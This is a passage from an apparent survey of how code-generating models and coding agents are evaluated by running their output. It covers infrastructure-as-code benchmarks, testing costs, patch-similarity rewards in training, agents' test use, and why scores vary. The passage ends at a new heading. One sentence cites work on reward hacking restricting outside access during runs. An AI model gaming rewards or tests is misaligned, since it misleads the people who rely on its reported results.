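Tools such as Terraform read a description of servers, databases and permissions, and create them in a cloud provider's data centres. *IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models write these descriptions for Amazon's cloud, AWS. GPT-4 got 19.36% right, compared with 86.6% on EvalPlus, a benchmark of short Python problems with added tests.

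IaC-Eval relies on a dry run. The command `terraform plan` works out what Terraform would create without creating it, and a second program checks the plan against rules written for the task. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found that the dry run still needed an AWS account and that setup mistakes could create real resources. Only 59% of the benchmark's reference solutions passed the dry run, and 117 of its 458 sets of rules had errors or were too strict.

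Nekrasov and colleagues corrected the rules and reference solutions, and replaced AWS with LocalStack, a program that emulates most AWS services on an ordinary computer. GPT-4o then solved 27.1% of the tasks, so they were hard for models of that period even after these corrections. An emulator removes the need for an AWS account, but a configuration can pass on the emulator and fail on AWS where the two differ.

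Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested generated files on the real AWS. They chose Amazon's own tool, CloudFormation, over Terraform because it groups everything it creates into a "stack" that can be deleted in one step. A failed Terraform attempt can leave half-built resources that someone has to find and remove. For each of 153 tasks, they deployed the generated file in an empty account, checked that the resources worked, and deleted them. Of the files that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed to deploy.

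Some of those failures reflect the test more than the model. The most common error, 14.7% of the total, was a setting without a value, such as the name of a login key. Models often leave such settings blank for the user to fill in, but an automatic test has no user to do this. Successful deployment is also weak evidence that a file does what the user wanted. After error messages and human hints, every model could get over 90% of its files to deploy, but in a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the models' final files had all the resources and settings that an expert judged necessary.

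Projects can also describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language, using Amazon's CDK toolkit. *SWE-InfraBench*, by Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, has models edit existing CDK projects and scores the edits with tests.

### Phones, circuit boards and special processors

Phone software can sometimes be built and tested without a phone. Li and colleagues tried RepoLaunch on 25 Android projects and 25 for embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. It built and tested 23 of the Android projects (92%) and 22 of the embedded ones (88%) in Linux containers, without phones or circuit boards. With samples this small, the true Android rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%.

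The choice of projects explains much of this success. The Android list consists largely of libraries and programming tools that can mostly run on an ordinary computer, such as the networking library OkHttp. The embedded list includes the home automation program Home Assistant. Li and colleagues left out Windows-based embedded projects because these often came as finished programs without tests.

A test run may also succeed without running the device-specific code. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026), in *EnvAgent*, warn that a container can build and start while tests are silently skipped because an optional component is missing. If a project skips its camera tests when there is no camera, the run could look successful even though the generated camera code is wrong. Researchers should count skipped tests separately and confirm that at least one test runs the generated code.

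Li and colleagues wanted to test macOS and iOS projects but found no public container images for either system, which they attribute mainly to Apple's policy. Testing on Windows was possible but harder than on Linux, and RepoLaunch built 70.5% of the versions it tried for Windows-specific tasks.

People write code for graphics processors mainly to make it fast. Testers can check whether its answer is right by imitating the arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they need the real chip to measure its speed. Quantum programs can run on a simulator as long as they are small. A full simulation of n quantum bits stores 2ⁿ complex numbers, at 16 bytes each with standard precision. Thirty bits take about 17 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold, but forty take about 17.6 terabytes.

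### From a parser to the real system

The substitutes for full execution run roughly from weak to strong:

| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A chatty introduction before a YAML file | A required setting that is missing |
| Linting | A GitHub Actions job that doesn't name a machine to run on | A path that doesn't exist in the project |
| Compiling | Text passed to a function that needs a number | Subtraction where the task asks for a sum |
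| Dry run | A server attached to a network that the file never defines | A type of server that the chosen region doesn't offer |
| Mocked service, which returns prepared replies | A crash when the service reports an error | A change in the real service's replies |
| Simulator or emulator | A web address that doesn't lead to the right program | A limit on the real account |
| Real system | A reference to a disk image that the provider has withdrawn | A database that works but is open to the whole internet |

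Not every check applies to every kind of code; YAML, for example, doesn't compile. The order is also approximate, because a dry run may examine a whole configuration without executing any of the program's logic, while a test with a mocked service executes logic but may cover only a small part of the program.

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, shows what each extra check adds. Using 186 updated tasks from IaC-Eval, Jouini recorded whether each file failed Terraform's validation, the dry run or the task's rules. These are the shares of files still passing after each step:

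| Model | Validation | Dry run | Task's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22.6% | 18.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 51.1% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 77.4% | 62.4% |

The simplest check ranks the three models correctly, as expected when they are so far apart. But it catches 90% of Qwen's failures and only 40% of GPT-5.4's. Better models make fewer of the mistakes that a simple check can find, so a check that was good enough for last year's models may miss most of the failures in this year's.

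The last step also depends on how clearly the task states its requirements. Jouini let GPT-4o look up documentation and correct its files after error messages, which left 14 files that failed only the task's rules. When the prompt included the rules, that number fell to three. Some of the 14 had probably failed because the task description left out requirements, though seeing the rules also helps a model meet requirements it had overlooked.

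Weak checks can also reject working code. Zhang and colleagues' first step included a YAML style checker that rejected extra spaces inside brackets, which YAML allows. These spaces accounted for 2.92% of all recorded errors. One model, o3-mini, made three-quarters of these errors and often repeated them after feedback that the format was wrong. Its files did not reach deployment until it removed the spaces, so its score partly measured formatting.

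## What running and sampling cost in computing

Once a benchmark has working environments, its users still have to pay for every evaluation, because each new model has to write new programs and someone has to test them. The cost is roughly:

cost = tasks × samples per task × (generation cost + test time × machine price) + image storage

Generation cost is the price of having the model produce one program. Images are the stored containers in which the programs run.

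### A worked bill

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 500 tasks, each with a test suite that takes five minutes to run. Ten samples per task give 5,000 programs, which take 417 machine-hours to test. With 200 samples per task, the number Chen and colleagues drew for HumanEval, testing takes 8,333 machine-hours. That is 347 days on one machine, or about five and a half days on 64 machines for the same total rent.

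We assume that a machine costs 20 cents an hour, close to what the CloudEval-YAML team paid, and that the model reads 400 tokens and writes 200 for a short function. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5's price as $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so each function costs a quarter of a cent. For an agent, the table uses $3.26, the median cost of one SWE-bench Verified task on that leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on several benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026) calculated this median in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*.

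| | 10 samples per task | 200 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | 417 machine-hours | 8,333 machine-hours |
| Testing cost | $83 | $1,667 |
| Generation cost, short functions | $12.50 | $250 |
| Generation cost, agents | $16,300 | $326,000 |
| Time to compute similarity scores instead | 2 minutes | 36 minutes |

The last row uses the speed at which the CloudEval-YAML team computed its similarity scores, about 46 files per second.

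Testing costs almost seven times as much as generation for short functions with slow tests, but adds only about half a percent to the cost of an agent's work. Keeping a machine running for two hours while the agent works would add only 40 cents to the $3.26. Similarity scoring therefore saves a lot of money on functions in large repositories but very little on agents, because the agent's work costs the same however it is scored. If the tests take only a second, as they might for a HumanEval problem, generation also costs more than testing for short functions, but the total is small.

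Five minutes per program is also a high estimate for SWE-bench, which runs only the tests chosen for each task and can run several at once. SWE-bench's documentation estimates that an eight-core machine can score the 300 tasks of the smaller SWE-bench Lite in about 15 minutes. That is about three seconds of machine time per patch, a hundredth of the time assumed above, and would reduce the 8,333 hours to about 83, although an eight-core machine may cost more than 20 cents an hour.

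### Disk space and memory

The 15-minute estimate is for a machine that already has a finished image for every task. If the machine stores only the parts that tasks share and rebuilds the rest, the same job takes about 50 minutes. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* recommends at least eight processors, 16 GB of memory and 120 GB of disk space, but storing every image takes much more disk space than that.

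The disk space that Docker images need depends on how much of their content they share. Docker builds images in layers and stores each shared layer only once. SWE-bench's developers estimated that the images for all 2,294 tasks took up about 2,000 GB. Epoch AI counted each shared layer once and got 684 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB), or 189 GiB for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Much of that was still duplicated data. In a typical Django image, 291 MB of the 330 MB top layer was the project's change history, and SWE-bench has 850 Django tasks. If the history was about that size in every Django image, the copies took up roughly 250 GB in total. Epoch AI moved the history and some large packages into shared layers and turned off a download cache, which cut the full set to 67 GiB and Verified to 30 GiB. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) reports shrinking Verified to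 5 GiB. The company says setting up the original images on a new machine could take 30 hours, partly because of download limits.

Disk space is cheap. At two cents per gigabyte per month, the original Verified images would cost about $4 a month to store, and the 26 terabytes of SWE-rebench V2 about $520. Memory can be a tighter limit. For their 45,320 daVinci-Env environments, Fu and colleagues allowed each container four processor cores and 24 GB of memory. Their machines had 32 cores and 128 GB, enough cores for eight containers but enough memory for only five at the full allowance.

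The formula also leaves out the engineers' time. Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* describes how its team had to find a way to build images and run containers on multiple machines, because the standard SWE-bench software they started with could use only one.

### Bills for testing agents

HAL is the best-documented example of what a large agent comparison costs. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average evaluation cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, where agents use websites. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that to cost about $20,000.

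HAL uses only 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Ndzomga found that one run on those 50 cost a median of $163, and individual configurations ranged from 8 cents to $32 per task. Programming-contest problems were much cheaper, at a median of 18 cents each. Some software benchmarks cost more. *EarlyEval (2026)* cites a public leaderboard on which a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of three leading models, and over $2,200 for one of those two.

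These costs go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Costs can also be hard to compare when people calculate them differently, for example if some ignore the discount for text the provider has already processed. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found the accounting in HAL's records inconsistent enough to distort comparisons between agents, and recalculated the costs from token counts.

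Testing agents on fewer tasks saves money. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, doesn't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The best selection methods ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents were built on unfamiliar harnesses. They were much worse at predicting an agent's score, so a researcher who wants a pass rate still needs the full benchmark. The method also needs results from earlier agents, which a new benchmark doesn't have. *EarlyEval* instead saves money by predicting whether an attempt will succeed and stopping it early.

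### How many samples are enough

A precise estimate of pass@k needs many more than k samples per task. Suppose each sample has a 5% chance of passing, so the true pass@10 is 40%. With ten samples, the estimate for one task has a standard deviation of 0.49. With 200 samples, the counting formula reduces that to about 0.10. Over 164 such tasks, the sampling error of the average falls from about 3.8 percentage points to 0.8, but generating and testing the programs takes 20 times as much computing.

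Researchers can often afford repeated runs when the tasks are short functions. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) ran every agent five times on all 164 HumanEval problems and reported confidence intervals along with the cost. HAL uses much more expensive benchmarks, and Kapoor and colleagues say that cost forced them to rely on single runs for most of it. Fu and colleagues average pass@1 over two runs for the models they trained on daVinci-Env. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, uses five attempts per task, but with only 89 tasks this is fewer attempts than one pass over SWE-bench Verified.

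When money is limited, it usually makes sense to try more tasks instead of repeating the same ones. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks, and two-thirds of the variance in its results comes from differences in task difficulty. Trying 500 tasks once each estimates its pass rate on similar tasks with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Trying 50 tasks ten times each costs the same but has a standard error of 5.8 points. But a single attempt per task can't show how consistent the agent is on any one task.

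A pass@1 score can also depend on generating many samples per task, which the label doesn't show. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) report that their model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified at pass@1. They generated 500 patches for each task, ranked them with the help of up to 30 generated tests, and submitted only the top-ranked one. The score was 33.6% with 20 patches per task and 40.0% with 160, so the last 340 patches added one percentage point. The pass@1 label is correct because only one patch per task reached the official tests, but someone who generates a single patch shouldn't expect the same score.

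Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Sample-Efficient Code Generation* that AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generated a million programs per problem, which took about as much computation as training the model. They propose to stop generating a program as soon as it contains a syntax error that later lines can't repair, and to give more samples to problems the model seems likely to solve. On their hardest set, this matched the success rate of 100 samples per problem with 16% fewer samples.

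### What an LLM judge costs

An LLM judge doesn't need an execution environment, but it requires a model call for every program. When testing ICE-Score, Zhuo had nearly 200 programs for each HumanEval problem. Running the tests on all of them would have been easy, but he called judging them all "computationally expensive" and randomly chose 20 per problem.

At the GPT-5 prices above, a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 costs about 0.6 cents per program, enough to buy nearly two minutes of testing at 20 cents an hour. Judging 100,000 programs would cost $625, while testing them would cost $1,667 with five-minute test suites or less than $6 with one-second tests. Judges have the greatest cost advantage over tests when the tests are slow or nobody has built an environment. CODE-DITING's majority vote takes seven calls per program, but its small models cost less to run.

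### SWE-RL's choice of reward

The computing needed to run code matters even more in training, where a model may produce hundreds of thousands of programs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to train a model this way on real software changes, but decided against rewarding it for passing tests because of the computing required to run the code and the lack of environments to run it in.

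Their reward compares the model's patch with the one the developers wrote:

reward = −1 if the answer has the wrong format; otherwise, the similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1

Training took 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, for a total of 819,200 attempts. If each attempt had required a five-minute test suite, running the tests would have taken about 68,000 machine-hours and cost roughly $14,000 at 20 cents an hour. Getting enough environments was probably the bigger obstacle. Training could use up to 51,200 different problems, while SWE-Gym, an early collection of training environments, had only about 2,400 tasks.

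Similarity scores suit this job better than judging a single program, because the training method compares each attempt only with the other 15 attempts at the same problem. Training also needed partial credit. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and the model was worse at repairs than the one trained on similarity.

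Wei and colleagues also compared their model, trained with a similarity reward, with one trained on worked examples made from the same changes. Both had to write a single patch and were told which files to edit. The model trained with the similarity reward fixed 34.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and the other fixed 29.6%, although both nearly always used the right format. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful from patch similarity, but it doesn't show how much better a reward based on running tests would have been. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage working solutions that differ from the developers', and they plan to add execution.

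Later studies found better rewards that also avoid running code. *Satori-SWE* (2025) got better results from a reward model, trained to score patches, and concluded that simple text matching may not be reliable enough. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) had a language model judge how similar two patches were in meaning, which worked better than comparing their text. Text similarity scores below 0.5 tended to be unreliable.

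In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that adding a reward model's score to the test result raised the trained agent's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by three percentage points over tests alone. They attribute the gain to the score's ability to distinguish between attempts that all pass or all fail. But they had trained the reward model on attempts labelled by tests, so the score still depended on execution. A reward model can also be good at choosing the best of several patches but bad for training. They tried two that were almost equally good at choosing, and training with one of them collapsed.

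None of this directly compares patch similarity with tests for the same model and training tasks. Many developers have chosen tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that execution-based rewards are still the most common, and recommends checking that any substitute tracks actual success. Qwen3-Coder's developers trained it by running code in 20,000 environments in parallel, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Wei and colleagues' choice of patch similarity made sense when few environments existed, but that reason is much weaker now.

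### Repair agents that could not run tests

Agents also run code while they work, which adds to the computing needed to generate a solution. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 published records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 times for one combination of agent and model to 18.7 for others.

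Lin and colleagues then gave three agents the same 200 tasks under five sets of rules, for 3,000 attempts in all. Under the strictest rules, they told the agent not to run the project's tests and didn't install the packages it needed. Under the loosest, the agent could run anything. They scored every patch with the official tests.

| Agent and benchmark | Solved without running tests | Solved with no limits | Change in tokens without tests | Change in time without tests |
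|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | −56% | −48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | −62% | −54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | −14% | −8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | −1% | 0% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | −26% | −43% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | −68% | −67% |

The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, lost an average of only 1.25 percentage points. Claude Code saved more than half its tokens, while Codex saved few because it used many either way. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any agent, but each row has only 100 tasks, so a loss of several points could easily go undetected. Only the Codex result on Verified was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points.

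The ban also didn't stop all testing. Claude Code still got about 0.4 usable test results per task, compared with about five when it had no limits. When the researchers blocked the test commands themselves, it solved 63% of the Verified tasks, four percentage points lower than with no limits.

Agents may also need tests less on SWE-bench because they remember some of the solutions. Lin and colleagues argue against this, partly because the model used in OpenCode was trained before Verified came out. But Verified was selected from older tasks whose fixes were already public, so the model could have seen them. Lin and colleagues also found that Claude Code wrote the same patch with and without tests on only 24% of tasks, and Codex on 1%, so word-for-word copying is unlikely to explain most of the results. A model could still remember roughly where a bug was and how the developers fixed it.

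Agents' own tests were often misleading. When an agent failed a task under both sets of rules and had run tests on its patch, those tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. Some of the official tests may have been unfair, but agents also tend to check only the cases they thought of. An agent may therefore save money by running fewer tests while it works, but whoever scores its patch still needs tests that the agent didn't write.

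## Do execution scores repeat?

An agent that solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks in one run may solve 58% in the next. Hu and colleagues cited such fluctuation as a reason for leaving out test results for InlineCoder, and they blamed the environment because the same outputs got different results. In most evaluations, though, the outputs also differ because the model writes new code for every run. Scores can also change because of the machine, the tests and packages, or mistakes in the scoring software. Saving a model's programs and rescoring them under fixed conditions removes only some of this variation.

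### New code on every run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three openly available models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks with the simpler harness.

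The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is usually about three standard deviations, which is larger than the likely difference between any two runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A two-point gain reported from one run of each system could easily be due to chance.

Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should choose the most likely token every time. With the other harness, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks at this setting. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the system is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. Temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to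 20.4% with the simpler harness, so a researcher who chose it for repeatability would have measured a much weaker system.

A small difference early in an attempt can change whether it succeeds. In two attempts at a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens at temperature 0, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

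Average scores hide much of this variation. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs on SWE-bench Lite that all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If c of n attempts at a task passed, then:

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% with the simpler harness. The difference means that on about 27% of the tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

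The service that runs the model can also add errors. Epoch AI tested open models on science questions through several providers, and some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. One provider did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason. None of these questions involved running code. A cut-off program would lower a similarity score as well as an execution score.

### Another 500 tasks

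Even a perfectly consistent model would probably get a different score on another set of equally hard tasks. If it attempts N tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the usual estimate of the error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

For 500 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points. For HumanEval's 164 problems, it is 3.9.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this error into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from the model's own randomness. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with the simpler harness, so the formula gives a total standard error of 2.15 points. Its scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which leaves about 1.85 points for the choice of tasks (√(2.15² − 1.1²)). Averaging over more runs would reduce the 1.1 but not the 1.85.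 The 1.85 does not affect whether another laboratory would get the same score on the same 500 tasks.

Comparing two models task by task can reduce the error from the choice of tasks, because an unusually hard task tends to lower both models' scores. Suppose two models each solve about half of HumanEval. According to Wang, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if the researcher treats them as independent, and by about eight points if the researcher compares them task by task. Also averaging over enough attempts at each task can reduce the required difference to two to four points. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for comparing similar models than for estimating one model's pass rate.

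Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. Their figures follow from a standard formula, in which σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, a researcher needs nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Nine runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require 4,500 attempts per agent, and the result still applies only to those tasks.

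### How much memory the agent gets

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks. The company had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the memory listed for the task, while the official leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

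Anthropic then tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the listed resources to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the listed resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate hardly changed between strict enforcement and the threefold setting, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold setting and no limit, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6. Overall, the success rate was six points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

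The extra memory evidently let agents use methods they could not use before. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some agents begin by installing a large collection of data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use little memory to agents that can make use of large tools.

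The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of those tasks ten times each, and quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company recommends that benchmarks specify both the memory guaranteed to a container and the higher limit at which the system stops it. It also advises readers to doubt leads of less than three points unless they know the setups matched. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later used the same method to set its tasks' resources.

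Restricting outside access during a run can also lower an agent's score, as Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

Anthropic's limits applied while the agents were working, so the limits could change the code the agents wrote as well as the test results. Similarity scores would have the same problem, because an agent that runs out of memory before writing its solution leaves nothing to compare with the reference.

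### Tests and packages that change

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the code is unchanged. Its result may depend on how quickly the machine responds, the order in which the tests run, or a website. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. Those figures come from ordinary development. Benchmark builders often remove tasks whose results vary, as Badertdinov and colleagues did for SWE-rebench V2.

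Rare random failures can add up because a program usually has to pass every test. If each test independently has a 0.1% chance of failing a correct function, a correct function with 98 tests, the average in RepoExec, would fail about 9% of the time, and one with 313, the average in REPOCOD, would fail 27% of the time. Such failures are also hard to find. Hai and colleagues gave each RepoExec test ten trial runs, which would expose a test with this failure rate only 1% of the time. A simple remedy is to rerun the tests for every program that failed, under the same rule for every model, since a program with a real fault will normally fail again.

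Packages can also change between one evaluation and the next. Docker builds an image from the instructions in a Dockerfile, which may install a package without specifying its version. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) took 5,298 Dockerfiles that had built successfully on GitHub in 2023 and tried to build them again less than two years later. Of these, 3,836 (72%) still built. The researchers could compare the packages in the old and new images for 1,096 of those, and only 70 had the same versions throughout. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

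A benchmark builder can avoid this by storing the finished image as well as the recipe, but someone has to keep the image available. Malka and colleagues knew where 3,620 of the original images had been stored, but 2,079 of them were gone. Listing exact package versions in the recipe helps but doesn't guarantee the same result. The recipes for Docker's official images did better than the others, and 88% still built.

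Stored images don't protect a task that relies on something outside the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with finished images, but when its developers released version 2.1 in May 2026, they reported that outside dependencies had changed in nine of the 89 tasks. Another eight tasks had allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. The developers fixed 28 tasks in all, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Ré compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Faulty tasks can therefore make scores much too low with little effect on the ranking.

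Sometimes an evaluator can't get an environment to work and leaves the task out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of those 477, it would score 70.0%. Its score on all 500 tasks could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

### Mistakes in the scoring software

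A score can repeat exactly and still be wrong if the software that reads the test results makes the same mistakes on every run. SWE-bench uses a log parser to read the results, and *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it misread many of them. In one Django task, the testing tool printed a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next, and the parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. With a corrected parser, Yu and colleagues found 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the original had wrongly marked as passing.

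*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a larger error on HAL, the agent leaderboard. In a benchmark where agents change flight bookings for simulated customers, the scoring software checked an attempt only if the conversation ended in a particular way. A general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the software checked only 51% of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. It checked 98% of the attempts by an agent built for the benchmark. This benchmark didn't involve generated code, but the same error could occur in any benchmark that waits for an agent to finish properly.

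The general-purpose agent appeared to be 13 percentage points worse than the other agent on tasks that involved the booking database. Liu rescored the saved attempts using the benchmark's own rules, without rerunning either agent, and the general-purpose agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

Liu also found that HAL counted some model calls twice when adding up costs. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs that had logs. HAL's published prices, including the median of $3.26 per SWE-bench Verified task, may therefore be too high. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed these errors and added warnings within five weeks, but they haven't yet corrected the published numbers.

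Rescoring saved attempts is safe only if the software can still read them. A newer version of τ²-bench, a related benchmark, misidentified four old files and recreated their environments without some of the necessary tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished and printed a result. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts the software scored, the exact software version, and every result that changes after an update.

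In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. How researchers count these runs can matter as much as the choice of model. If an agent solves 282 of 500 tasks and the container crashes on 30 others, its score is 56.4% when crashes count as failures and 60.0% when they are left out. When Masters and colleagues applied different reporting rules to the same saved outputs from several kinds of benchmark, the scores changed by up to 20.9 points.

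### Scoring the same code again

The best way to test InlineCoder's complaint is to score the same code repeatedly. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using saved patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites itself. They reran the tests for 1,929 of its SWE-bench Verified results in fresh containers without a network connection. They tested each patch three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core.

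| Comparison | Results that differed |
|---|---|
| Three runs under the same conditions | 2 of 1,929 (0.10%) |
| Four processor cores and a quarter of one | the same 2 |
| Original images and rebuilt images | 16 of 1,929 (0.83%) |
| New runs and the originally recorded results | 23 of 1,929 (1.19%) |
| Saved test logs, read again by the scoring software | 7 of 6,006 (0.12%) |

Both unstable results came from one task in the documentation tool Sphinx. Of the 23 disagreements with the original results, seven arose because the benchmark's list of required tests had changed, and nine because a test needed a web page that the isolated container couldn't reach. The other seven, all on one Django task, disappeared when the researchers used a second machine.

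This variation is tiny compared with the variation from sampling the model. If the tests gave the wrong result at random for 1% of patches, ten times the share that proved unstable, that would add a standard deviation of about 0.45 points on 500 tasks. The total standard deviation would rise from 1.5 points, the median from sampling alone, to only 1.57.

The patches came from just three well-known Python projects, so results on other benchmarks may be less stable. The agent's best version stayed in first place, but it had led by 13 of 200 tasks, so this is weak evidence that closer rankings would hold. Still, the experiment shows that running repository code doesn't have to produce fluctuating results, so InlineCoder's developers probably needed a better environment more than a different score.

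The environment also has to suit more than one solution. In a second experiment, Ding, Tong and colleagues used tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in which the reference solution changed the version of a Go package. They built a container that held only the packages the reference solution needed. Six of 15 previously accepted patches then failed every time because they used other package versions, and all six passed once the researchers supplied those versions. A container like this would therefore give repeatable but wrong results. The failure rate isn't typical, because the researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble.

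The complaint that execution scores fluctuate is often justified when the score depends on how fast the code runs, and fixed containers are much less effective for these tasks. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 740 tasks that ask for faster code and ran their reference solutions three times on each of four types of cloud machine. On the benchmark SWE-Perf, only 48 of the 140 reference solutions were faster than the original code in every run, and only 11 always met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement. The typical improvement was just 0.03%, far too small to measure even though the machines weren't unusually noisy. The other two benchmarks had much larger speed gains, and on one of them 411 of 498 solutions met the standard every time.

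For ordinary tests, scoring saved programs in a stored image removes the variation caused by sampling, the agent's memory limits and changed packages. It doesn't remove flaky tests, tests that contact outside services, or mistakes in the scoring software. Similarity scores avoid the problems with tests and packages, but their software can also have errors. The two largest sources of ordinary variation, the model's sampling and the limited number of tasks, affect both kinds of score.

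A steady score is useful only if it also reflects whether programs work. If similarity separates working programs from broken ones as weakly as Naik's results imply, a model that passes 60% of its tasks scores only about 0.1 standard deviations higher than one that passes 30%. On a test-based score, the same two models differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. The number of tasks needed to tell the models apart is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so similarity scoring would require about 36 times as many tasks.

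## Which published results can be compared

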